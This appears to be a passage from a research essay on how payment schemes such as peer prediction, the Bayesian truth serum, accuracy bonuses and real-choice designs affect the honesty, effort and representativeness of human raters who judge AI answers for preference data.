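Even without collusion, raters may stop reporting honestly. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, point out that people's impressions are more fine-grained than the two answers they can give. In their example, adapted here to essay rating, each rater's impression is a number that averages zero, and the buyer asks raters to call an essay "good" if their impression is above 0.1 and "poor" otherwise. A rater whose impression is 0.11 should say "good", but thinks there is only a 48% chance that a peer's impression is also above 0.1. Saying "poor" is therefore more likely to match the peer's answer, and earns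 more on average.

Once raters like this one switch, the effective cut-off rises to perhaps 0.13. Those just above the new cut-off then have the same reason to switch, and so on until everyone says "poor". In this example, only a cut-off of exactly zero avoids the drift, and even the slightest error restarts it. The drift can happen without anyone planning a fraud, but it depends on raters thinking about their peers in considerable detail, which tired people on a piece rate may not do.

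### Treating an answer as a forecast

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a rule that protects minority views. They called it peer prediction, a name that now covers the whole family of rules. The buyer uses one rater's answer to forecast what another rater will say, then pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

Suppose the buyer knows that people who prefer the longer letter expect 80% of others to choose it, while people who prefer the plainer letter expect 60% of others to choose the longer one. The buyer pays for these forecasts using the quadratic scoring rule, up to $1.

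| Rater's answer | Pay if the other rater chooses the longer letter | Pay if the other rater chooses the plainer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Longer (a forecast of 80% for the longer letter) | 96 cents | 36 cents |
| Plainer (a forecast of 60% for the longer letter) | 84 cents | 64 cents |

If the other raters answer honestly, a rater who prefers the plainer letter expects to earn 76 cents for saying so and 72 cents for choosing the longer one. Honesty pays more even though this rater expects to be in the minority. A rater who prefers the longer letter expects 84 cents for an honest answer and 80 cents for a false one.

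But if everyone says "longer" without looking, everyone earns 96 cents, compared with an average of 82 cents when everyone is honest. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, identify this as a major problem with the method. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it, but so is everyone giving the same answer every time. They show how to change the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium when there are two possible answers. The buyer still has to know how raters' opinions are related, which in the example means knowing the 80% and 60% figures.

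The rule also gives raters little reason to read the letters. In this example, three-quarters of raters prefer the longer letter on average. If the others answer honestly, a rater who knows this can expect 81 cents for saying "longer" without reading, and 82 cents for reading both letters and answering honestly. If reading takes 20 cents' worth of effort, the buyer would have to raise the maximum payment from $1 to more than $20 to make reading worthwhile.

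### Subtracting the agreement that comes for free

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a rule specifically for raters who choose how hard to work. It uses the fact that each rater judges many comparisons. Suppose the buyer randomises which answer appears on the left. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a comparison that two raters both judged, and give one point if they chose the same side.
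2. Look at other comparisons, some judged only by one rater and some only by the other, and find the share in which each rater chose the left.
3. Work out how often two people with those shares would agree by chance.
4. Subtract that figure from the point for agreement.

If x and y are the two raters' shares of left-hand choices, then

reward = agreement − [x × y + (1 − x) × (1 − y)]

For example, if one rater chose the left option in six of ten other comparisons and the other did so in four of ten, they would agree by chance 48% of the time. Each earns 0.52 points if they agree on the shared comparison and loses 0.48 if they don't. The buyer converts points into money at a fixed rate and can add a base payment so that no rater owes anything.

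The table shows the average reward for pairs of raters who behave in different ways. Careful raters are right 90% of the time.

| How the two raters answer | Agreement on the shared comparison | Agreement expected by chance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose the left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is careful and the other always chooses the left | 50% | 50% | 0 |
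| Both are careful and honest | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Both are careful and always report the opposite | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Both always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A rater who always gives the same answer earns nothing, because the deduction cancels all of the agreement this produces. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Reporting the opposite of one's judgment pays the same, as Kong and colleagues note, but only if everyone does it. The buyer needs only a few judgments of each comparison and doesn't have to know in advance how often each answer is right.

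The last row of the table seems to contradict the proof because the proof assumes that raters get only an imperfect impression of which answer is truly better from a comparison. Real answers have other features, such as length, that two raters can use to agree without judging quality. Frongillo and colleagues mention the same weakness in essay grading, where graders could base their marks on the first word. This is a serious defect for preference data, because raters who choose answers by appearance do more damage than raters who choose at random, and here they earn more than careful raters.

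The reward for care also shrinks when most items have the same answer. If nine in ten AI responses are safe, two careful raters who each judge safety correctly 90% of the time earn an average of only 0.115 points. The buyer has to pay almost three times as much per point to give them the same reason to work.

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every item has a true answer, even if nobody knows it, and that careful people usually find it. When an item has no true answer, careful raters may hardly agree more than careless ones. If people divide 60 to 40 over each pair of condolence letters, two honest raters agree 52% of the time and earn 0.02 points on average. To cover 20 cents' worth of effort, the buyer would have to pay $10 a point. A rater would then gain or lose about $5 on each comparison, almost entirely by luck. After 1,000 comparisons, about one careful rater in ten would have a total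 below zero, the average for someone who flips coins.

This scheme also penalizes raters with minority tastes for answering honestly. The deduction depends on how often raters choose the left option in general, not on how popular a particular letter is. Suppose a rater prefers the plainer letter but can see that 60% of people will like the longer one. Choosing the longer letter earns an average of 0.10 points, while the honest answer loses an average of 0.10. To prevent this, the buyer would need to base the deduction on each letter's popularity.

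### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed such a rule in 2004 and called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. A rater then earns a high score if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula for an answer's score as

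score = log(share of people who gave the answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted)

The full method also pays people for accurate predictions.

Suppose, as before, that raters who prefer the plainer letter predict that 40% of people will choose it, while those who prefer the longer letter predict that 20% will choose the plainer one. If the plainer letter gets 40% of the votes, the geometric mean of all the raters' predictions for it is about 26%. The plainer letter's score is the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.26, or about 0.42.

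| Actual share who prefer the plainer letter | Score for choosing the plainer letter | Score for choosing the longer letter |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| 20% | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Someone who prefers the plainer letter expects the figures in the first row and earns more by stating that preference, despite expecting to be in the minority. Someone who prefers the longer letter expects the figures in the second row and also earns more by being honest. Each group thinks its taste is more common than the other group believes.

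This depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, and there is good evidence that they do. In a 1977 experiment, researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing.

The assumption can fail for experts, whose judgments a buyer may want most. Suppose a pharmacist prefers the ibuprofen answer with the warning and knows that only 10% of raters will choose it, because few have heard of the interaction. The other raters guess that 20% will choose it, since some people like short answers. Because fewer raters choose that answer than predicted, the pharmacist's honest choice scores about −0.62, while the dangerous answer scores about +0.11. An expert who knows that most raters lack the relevant knowledge would therefore earn more by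 agreeing with them.

Prelec's proof also requires people to start from the same beliefs and update them as a statistician would, so that everyone with the same preference makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real predictions vary considerably and that honesty is not the only equilibrium.

The number of raters is another obstacle. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the guarantee requires very many people to judge each item, which is too expensive for crowd work. Weaver and Prelec reply, in effect, that honest answers score best on average even in small groups, though scores are less stable. Either way, a buyer who collects one judgment per comparison can't use the method, and one who collects several must also pay for the time raters spend making predictions.

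### Cut-offs and finer impressions

Zhang and colleagues show that paying a bonus to everyone whose score passes a threshold, which may be the simplest way for a buyer to use one of these rules, can undo the incentive to be honest. Most of the rules guarantee that honesty gives the highest average score, but another strategy may give a better chance of a very high one.

They demonstrate this with the peer truth serum, a variant of output agreement that pays more for agreement on rare answers. Suppose 10% of AI responses get the label "unsafe". Two raters who both say "unsafe" earn 10 points each, and two who both say "safe" earn 1.1 each. If honest raters agree on "unsafe" in 5% of cases and on "safe" in 85%, they earn 1.4 points on average. A rater who always says "unsafe" earns only 1 point on average, but gets 10 points in 10% of cases instead of 5%. A buyer who paid a bonus only for high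 scores on individual items would encourage raters to call everything unsafe.

One remedy is to convert each score into a chance of winning a prize, as economists do when they pay for stated probabilities, but the lottery adds luck, which makes it harder for the buyer to tell careful raters from careless ones. Zhang and colleagues instead propose enforced agreement. The buyer fixes how often each answer should appear, for example the left in half of all comparisons. If a rater chooses the left too often, the buyer switches some of those choices at random before counting agreements, so the rater gains nothing by overusing the popular answer. Zhang and colleagues found that, compared with other rules with the same guarantee, this one responded more strongly to changes in effort, relative to the luck in the scores. It still doesn't prevent raters from always picking the longer answer, because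 that answer is on the left about half the time.

Fine impressions undermine output agreement but do less damage to Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Frongillo and colleagues find that under this rule, giving everyone's work the same label is no longer a stable outcome, while informative reporting can be. But often only one cut-off between "good" and "poor" is an equilibrium, and it depends on how impressions vary among raters. A buyer who asks raters to apply a stricter standard may therefore not get it. Frongillo and colleagues suggest letting raters choose among more categories, such as low, medium and high, then having the buyer decide which count as good.

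### What happened when researchers paid people this way

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum with a general-knowledge questionnaire that asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The researchers explained the serum to some participants in simple terms, telling them that an MIT professor had invented it and published it in *Science*, and that the top third of scorers would earn $25 each. They asked the comparison group to answer honestly and gave $25 to a third of them at random. Half of each group also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

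People paid using the serum claimed to know fewer of the invented items than the basic comparison group did, and about as many of the real ones. The serum had the largest effect when people also had the 10-cent incentive to exaggerate. The serum group took 7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds for the others, which Weaver and Prelec interpret as a sign of greater care.

The impressive description of the serum may explain some of this, since people who believe a formula can detect lies might be honest whatever the formula is. In a later experiment in the same paper, though, Weaver and Prelec paid people by their scores without explaining the method. People claimed fewer invented items as they went through the survey, which suggests that they learned from the scores themselves. The serum also worked better than asking people to sign an oath. But Prelec invented the method,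 so independent tests are stronger evidence.

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested a range of social and financial incentives on online workers doing content analysis. Workers were more accurate under schemes that combined money with a request to think about how their peers would answer. Most other schemes had weak effects. Thinking about what other people will notice may make workers read more closely, so the benefit need not come from the exact scoring formula.

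In *Validating Bayesian Truth Serum in Large-Scale Online Human Experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) found that the serum made people more honest in large online surveys. They used questions for which they knew how honest answers should be distributed, such as coin tosses, about half of which should come up heads. This is good evidence that the serum reduces lying, but reporting a coin toss requires no reflection, so it doesn't show whether the serum also makes people judge more carefully.

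The serum did less well on matters of opinion. An earlier study by Philipp Schoenegger found that it changed people's answers on agree-or-disagree scales. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) repeated the test in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They found no significant difference between people paid according to the serum and people paid just for finishing, and counted this as a failure to replicate, though a small effect remains possible. Perhaps the people in this study had little reason to lie. Weaver and Prelec's participants could exaggerate to look knowledgeable, and some could also earn 10 cents an item by doing so.

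Peer prediction has also backfired. Kong and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, in which some workers earned peer-prediction payments and others a flat fee. The workers paid a flat fee were honest more often. Workers only had to report a signal they had been given, so the payments could not increase effort. Kong and colleagues also point out that the workers saw the payments without any explanation of why honesty could be a good strategy, whereas a real buyer would presumably encourage honesty.

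None of these trials involved choosing between AI answers, but *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, with other models' answers in place of an answer key. It proves that honesty can remain the best strategy even when participants start from different beliefs, provided that the pool is large and diverse. That removes one unrealistic assumption, but a model trained on such scores differs from a human rater who wants to finish a batch quickly.

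A buyer could run the missing trial with comparisons like the ibuprofen one, where an expert knows the answer and the better-looking response is wrong. Raters would earn bonuses under one of these rules without knowing that the buyer had an answer key. If they chose the warning more often than raters on a flat fee, the rule would have made them check. If they agreed with one another more often without choosing the warning more often, the bonuses would have rewarded them for sharing a first impression.

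## How payment can invite or discourage dishonest answers

Premise 6 is that raters report what they conclude. Payment rules for judgments without an answer key are meant to ensure this by making honest reporting pay best, but they don't address other kinds of dishonesty, each of which pay affects differently. Someone who has never worked in a pharmacy can claim to be a pharmacist, ask a chatbot which ibuprofen answer is better, and submit its choice. Other raters may choose the answer they think the buyer wants, or the one that will push the trained model in a direction they like.

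### Dishonest or just inattentive

People can give false answers without lying. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". The study included 100 people on Prolific, 100 on a similar platform called Connect, and 1,000 on Mechanical Turk in two samples. Everyone received $1.15, or about $8 an hour. Someone who agrees with one statement in a pair should disagree with the other, so answers to the two should be negatively correlated.

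On Connect, 21 of the 27 pairs had a significant negative correlation, and on Prolific, 23 did. The remaining correlations were also negative. In both Mechanical Turk samples, 26 pairs had a significant positive correlation. For example, workers who said they talked a lot were more likely than others to say they rarely talked. Purely random clicking would give correlations near zero, but Kay explains that careless people often repeat one answer many times or alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree", so their answers to any two statements tend to be similar.

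Someone pretending to be talkative would agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, so a competent liar would not have produced this pattern. Kay also asked participants whether they were a large language model. In one Mechanical Turk sample, 37% said yes and 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought they were being asked what language they spoke. Neither answer would help someone trying to deceive a researcher.

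In the first sample, only the pair about being a Democrat or a Republican lacked a significant positive correlation. Kay suspects that workers answered it more carefully because they thought it might qualify them for future studies. If so, some of them could answer carefully when they expected to earn something from it.

The fee was $1.15 on every platform, so it can't explain the difference between platforms by itself, though people chose their own platform and may have valued the money differently. Selecting Mechanical Turk workers with good records didn't help much. Common attention checks would have excluded 47% of the first sample there and 61% of the second, which contained only workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Kay infers that buyers often approve careless work.

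In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Sulik criticises an earlier study for judging Mechanical Turk by unfiltered data, which he "couldn't recommend anyone ever do". Kay's result partly holds in filtered data. Among participants who passed the checks, 18 of the 27 pairs still had a significant positive correlation in the first sample, and 7 did in the second.

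Some bad answers come from dishonesty rather than inattention. Kay cites a study in which about 40% of Mechanical Turk participants said they lie in surveys there. But contradictory answers mostly come from people who weren't reading, and neither a promise of honesty nor a clever payment rule will have much effect on someone who doesn't read it.

### Claiming to qualify

If a buyer pays pharmacists $25 for a comparison and everyone else $1, other people have a reason to claim to be pharmacists. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on Mechanical Turk in which a substantial number of people misrepresented details such as their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify.

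Lying to qualify does more harm when the wanted group is rare. Suppose 1,000 people see an offer for pharmacists, 10 of them are pharmacists, and 5% of the others lie. The buyer gets 10 pharmacists and about 50 impostors, so about five in six of the "pharmacists" are false. Chandler and Paolacci likewise warn that impostors can supply a large share of the responses when researchers recruit rare groups.

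Even small payments can tempt people to lie about whether they qualify for a study. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which eligibility for a paid survey depended on flu vaccination status. Between 10% and 23% of participants misled researchers about whether they qualified, some of them for small sums.

Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a more extreme case. One of them invited Mechanical Turk workers who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 began the study, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some genuine reviewers may have left to avoid the trouble or to keep their Yelp name private, so the number of liars is uncertain.

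The buyer can remove much of the temptation by asking people's occupations before mentioning that pharmacists earn more. A person who doesn't know which answer pays more has no particular reason to give a false one, although Kay's remark about party membership suggests that workers sometimes guess. A professional licence is also easy to check, unlike a claim to be religious or recently bereaved.

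For the ibuprofen comparison, an impostor who looks up the interaction is as useful as a pharmacist. False claims do more damage when the buyer wants a group's own experience or preferences, such as which condolence letters bereaved people find kind, because an impostor can't look those up.

### Submitting an AI's answer

Looking something up is dishonest only if the rater presents the result as unaided work. The buyer of the ibuprofen comparison wants raters to look things up. Handing the whole judgment to an AI is a more serious problem if the buyer wants a person's view.

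For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarise a medical abstract. They expected this to take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who got the summary from a chatbot in one minute would earn at a rate of $60 an hour. The researchers estimated that workers had used AI to help with 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries.

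The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that people on Prolific had used AI for about a third of 168 summaries. In a second experiment with 720 people, estimated AI use fell from 28% to 16% when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and made it less convenient to use. Of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it.

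The summaries that appeared to come from an AI kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. A bonus for keeping keywords would therefore have gone more often to people who had delegated the work. The AI summaries were also much more alike, which makes them less useful to a buyer who wants to know how people differ.

Chatbots are especially convenient for summarising, so those figures are a poor guide to other work. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla, Werner and colleagues found that 45% of people copied or pasted text on a page with an open question (*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 2025). This is closer to an upper limit on chatbot use than an estimate of it, because people also copy text for innocent reasons.

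Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, paying $1.25 on both. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. In a Prolific version that was twice as long and paid twice as much, they suspected fewer people, but the difference was only between one person in 50 and four in 50.

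Many of the suspected AI users also seem to have been inattentive. Only 67% of them answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all got it right, so the suspected users who got it wrong had probably used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves.

Surveys completed entirely by AI appear to be rarer, but the measurements conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers detected automation in 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Most of the automated respondents on Mechanical Turk resembled old-fashioned scripts more than chatbots.

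Prolific funded that research and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The political scientist Sean Westwood, who has warned about AI in surveys, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) dispute his evidence in *Reply to Westwood*, and two of the five authors also have ties to Prolific.

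*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to identify AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But people probably pay more attention with a researcher present than at home, so some of the participants who failed online may have been careless humans.

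The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their Prolific records, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 1% of submissions. Although 68% of the participants had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases, or more than 200 each.

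The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these people also used other chatbots, which the researchers couldn't observe. It could also be lower among all workers, since many don't use ChatGPT every week. The assistance extended beyond writing. About 53% of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers, and 55% involved something subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. A buyer of preference data could therefore receive an AI's preferences presented as a person's.

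People seem to under-report using AI in studies, even in anonymous surveys. When Sehgal and colleagues asked other Prolific workers directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. A method that concealed individual answers produced an estimate of 14%. Yet about 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408 people with donated histories, at least 43% should have said yes. Some may have forgotten a single instance among hundreds of studies.

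### What pay does to AI use

Buyers rarely punish AI use. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others, so even if AI help caused the difference, it would cost a worker an average of 0.2 cents on a $2 task. Workers were paid in all 60 cases where the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI and the buyer had decided whether to pay. Buyers may often have had no way of knowing that a worker had used AI, but the worker's incentives are the same either way.

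Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on submissions that paid more. This doesn't show that raising a fee causes dishonesty, because better-paid tasks may also be harder or more tedious. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025) argues the opposite, that adequate pay improves data by signalling to participants that their answers are valuable. Both effects are possible, since a higher fee makes finishing quickly more profitable but might also make people feel they owe the buyer honest work.

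A bonus for accuracy could also encourage cheating, since it rewards correct answers even when people get them from someone or something else. *ChatBench* (2025) raised this concern about its pilot study, which offered people 10 cents for each question they answered correctly, alone or with a chatbot the study supplied. The bonus raised accuracy by only three percentage points, which suggests that few people used outside help. A bonus large enough to make people check a drug interaction might make cheating more tempting.

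Better evidence may come soon from an experiment that Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered as *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. It randomly varies the base fee, the bonus and the penalty for using AI among about 3,000 people on Prolific. The tasks include data labelling, and the registered end date is 31 December 2026.

### Saying what one's own side wants to hear

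Suppose a rater compares two AI answers about unemployment under a president the rater supports. One answer states that unemployment fell and the other that it rose. The rater thinks there is a 70% chance that it rose, but gets 5 cents' worth of satisfaction from choosing the flattering answer, that it fell. Without a bonus, the rater chooses the flattering answer. If the buyer pays a bonus of b cents for a correct answer, the honest choice is worth 0.7b cents on average and the flattering one is worth 0.3b + 5. The honest choice is worth more once the bonus exceeds 12.5 cents.

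If the rater is only 55% sure that unemployment rose, the bonus has to exceed 50 cents. Paying for "don't know" is cheaper. With a 20-cent bonus, the flattering answer is worth 14 cents to this rater and the honest guess 11, so the rater would do better to take 15 cents for saying "don't know". Someone who is 90% sure would still answer, because that earns 18 cents on average.

American Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions differently when the facts reflect well or badly on a party. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber, 2015) tested whether paying for correct answers would reduce this gap. In one experiment, a chance to win a $200 gift card for correct answers reduced it by more than half. In another, on Mechanical Turk, small payments for correct answers reduced it by about 60%, and adding a payment for "don't know" brought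 the reduction to about 80%.

In the same year, Prior, Sood and Khanna published *You Cannot Be Serious*, which reports similar experiments on perceptions of the economy. Small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between supporters and opponents of the president, and so did simply asking people to answer accurately.

Both teams concluded that some partisan answers are insincere, which Bullock and colleagues call cheerleading. People may also have responded to the money by guessing what the researchers believed. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment fell, but a 60% chance that the buyer's answer key lists it as rising. A bonus of more than 25 cents would make this rater answer insincerely. The partisan gap would narrow just as it does when a cheerleader becomes honest.

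People's acceptance of payments for "don't know" doesn't establish that their other answers were insincere, because someone unsure which answer would be marked correct would accept the payment too. The effect of simply asking for accuracy is better evidence of insincerity, since nobody was paid for guessing the answer key. Even so, people may take such a request as a hint that the researcher expects them to give up a favourite answer.

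Other studies found less evidence of partisan cheerleading, in which people give answers that favour their party without believing them. In 2018, Adam Berinsky tested whether Americans believed the political rumours they endorsed, such as the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim. He used methods other than payment for correct answers and found little sign that people were pretending. Peterson and Iyengar reported in 2021 that most of the partisan gap on factual questions remained when they paid for accuracy. Cheerleading may be more common on questions about unemployment figures, which few people remember, than on claims people have heard many times.

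For a buyer of preference data, the dispute matters most on contested questions. A bonus will lead raters to report what they believe if they trust the answer key, but if they think the buyer is biased, they will give the answers they think the buyer favors.

### Steering the trained model

Raters who care about the final model have another reason to misreport. Suppose three raters score how formal a chatbot's condolence letters should be, from 0 to 100, and the developer uses the average. Their honest scores are 30, 50 and 70, so the average is 50. If the third rater reports 100 instead of 70, the average rises to 60, which is closer to what that rater wants. The first rater can bring it back to 50 by reporting 0. Neither has gained, but the data now show far more disagreement than the raters actually have.

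If the developer uses the median, the middle score, the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median is 50 whether that rater reports 70 or 100. Only a score below 50 would change the median, and it would move it away from the rater's own view. But the median also ignores how far the outer scores are from the middle. If the honest scores were 50, 50 and 95, the average would be 65 but the median would be 50.

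Raters can also exaggerate when they only choose between pairs. Suppose five raters each compare three letters, X, Y and Z, in all possible pairs. Three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to X, and everyone likes Z least. If they all answer honestly, X wins eight comparisons and Y wins seven. If Y's two supporters falsely choose Z over X, X wins only six and Y ranks first with seven. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would also score Y highest, because every pair has the same number of judgments.

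In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse how much damage such raters can do and what must be given up to stop them. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They prove that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic rater can make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

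This is a worst case. With 40 raters and a simple average, one rater who exaggerates by 30 points moves the result by only 0.75 points. Most people wouldn't bother to exaggerate unless they cared a great deal or could coordinate with others.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, one that gives raters no incentive to answer dishonestly, cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit for k raters, however much data it has. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or limit the choice to two fixed options. Either restriction can produce a very poor result for the group as a whole.

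Their own method allows a little manipulation in return for a better result. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer, and chooses the model's behaviour cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Under their assumptions, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons would roughly halve it.

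The method also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature of the answers independently. This may be unrealistic if, for example, more formal letters also tend to be longer. Adding raters helps in one respect, but one part of the guaranteed error grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each one judges. If the buyer doubles the number of raters, each has to judge four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing.

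Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and don't use them, though they cite other researchers who design them. Ordinary pay may help in a simpler way, by attracting people who don't care what the model does. A contractor who will never use the chatbot has little reason to exaggerate a preference about condolence letters, but a volunteer from a campaign group might have a strong reason to.

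Experts may care more, because the model could compete with them and the usual fee for an hour's rating is small compared with what they earn over a career. *Labor as Capital* reports a large survey experiment in which full-time American workers chose to withhold expertise once they understood that sharing it could help an AI and weaken their own position. A pharmacist who rates drug advice could respond the same way, by choosing the correct answer but leaving out the reasons.

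### Making choices real

A buyer can give raters a personal reason to answer honestly by letting them receive what they choose. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experiments comparing real choices with hypothetical ones. On average, people stated values about three times as high when no real money was involved. The gap tended to be smaller for private goods than for public ones.

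A few extreme results raise that average. Murphy and colleagues analysed 28 studies in 2005 and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35. The gap also isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty. Someone who says they would pay $30 for a painting may believe it until they actually have to pay.

Market researchers have used real consequences to measure preferences as well as prices. In *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis* (2005), Ding, Grewal and Liechty asked diners at a Chinese restaurant to choose between dinner specials with different dishes and prices. Some diners made hypothetical choices, while others knew they might have to eat and pay for a meal they had chosen. From these choices, the researchers correctly predicted what 48% of the diners in the real-choice group would select from a new menu, compared with 26% in the hypothetical group.

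A buyer can give raters a reason to answer honestly by carrying out just one of their choices, picked at random. A rater who makes 20 choices does best by choosing honestly each time, because any of them could be the one carried out. For example, if a rater is comparing two letters and may have to send the chosen one to a grieving friend, it would be a mistake to pick the longer letter because it seems more impressive.

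This approach works only when the consequences fall on the rater alone. If the raters' combined choices determine one chatbot for all of them, they again have a reason to exaggerate. The approach also doesn't suit the ibuprofen comparison, because no responsible buyer would make a rater follow the dangerous advice.

Even a safe reward may encourage raters to answer a different question. A buyer could show raters letters from two chatbots, ask which chatbot's letters are kinder, and give each rater a month's free use of the chatbot they choose. A rater who mainly wants help with programming would have a reason to choose the chatbot that is better at programming, regardless of which letters they found kinder.

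## Who takes part when money is offered

Even if every rater is careful and honest, the buyer can still get the wrong preferences if the people who accept the money want different things from the people who will use the chatbot. Premise 7 is that the raters whom money attracts represent the people whose preferences the buyer wants.

### A careful and honest pool with the wrong average

A hypothetical chatbot has two kinds of users. Busy users make up 60% of the total, and 80% of them prefer a short answer to a long one. The other 40% have time to spare, and only 30% of them prefer the short answer. Overall, 60% of users prefer the short answer. The buyer then offers to pay every user to compare the two answers.

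| Offer | Busy users who accept | Other users who accept | Busy share of the pool | Votes for the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 an hour | 5% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| $30 an hour | 20% | 40% | 43% | 51% |
| Everyone takes part | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

At $6 an hour, the long answer gets more votes, even though nobody rushed or lied. A reward model trained on these votes would score it about 0.4 points higher than the short answer, while users as a whole favour the short answer by the same margin. Paying $30 an hour removes a little over half of this error.

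A buyer who knows which raters are busy can correct the result by weighting the votes. At $6 an hour, counting each busy rater's vote three times and every other vote as half a vote brings the result back to 60%. However, 1,000 votes weighted this way give only about as precise an estimate as 500 from a representative sample. Weighting also works only if busy people who accept the offer have the same tastes as busy people who decline it, so it would fail if, for example, the ones who accept are those who enjoy reading.

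### The least people will work for

Economists call the lowest pay at which someone will do a job their reservation wage. In *The Online Laboratory* (2010), Mechanical Turk workers answered questions and transcribed a paragraph for 30 cents, and the researchers then varied what they offered for more work. Workers were more likely to accept higher offers, and the median reservation wage was 14 cents an hour. Many must have had reasons other than pay for taking part, or very poor alternatives.

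A low fee shrinks the pool of participants, and it also makes the pool less representative if people's reservation wages, the lowest pay they will accept, are related to their other traits. Aksoy and Nevo (2025), in *Unlocking Insights into Prolific*, found strong correlations between participants' hourly reservation wages and their economic and socioeconomic characteristics. They conclude that the pay researchers choose affects who is in their samples, and that lower pay may bias those samples. They also found that participants generally approach studies honestly and diligently, so Prolific may resemble the example above, in which the raters do nothing wrong but the pool is still skewed.

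The experiment covers people who had already joined Prolific, so it misses those who would never sign up for paid surveys, and higher pay on Prolific won't bring them in. Reservation wages measured in an experiment may also poorly predict how people behave outside it. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, compared how the same Prolific workers responded to wage changes in an emoji-counting experiment and in their actual work, and found remarkably different behaviour.

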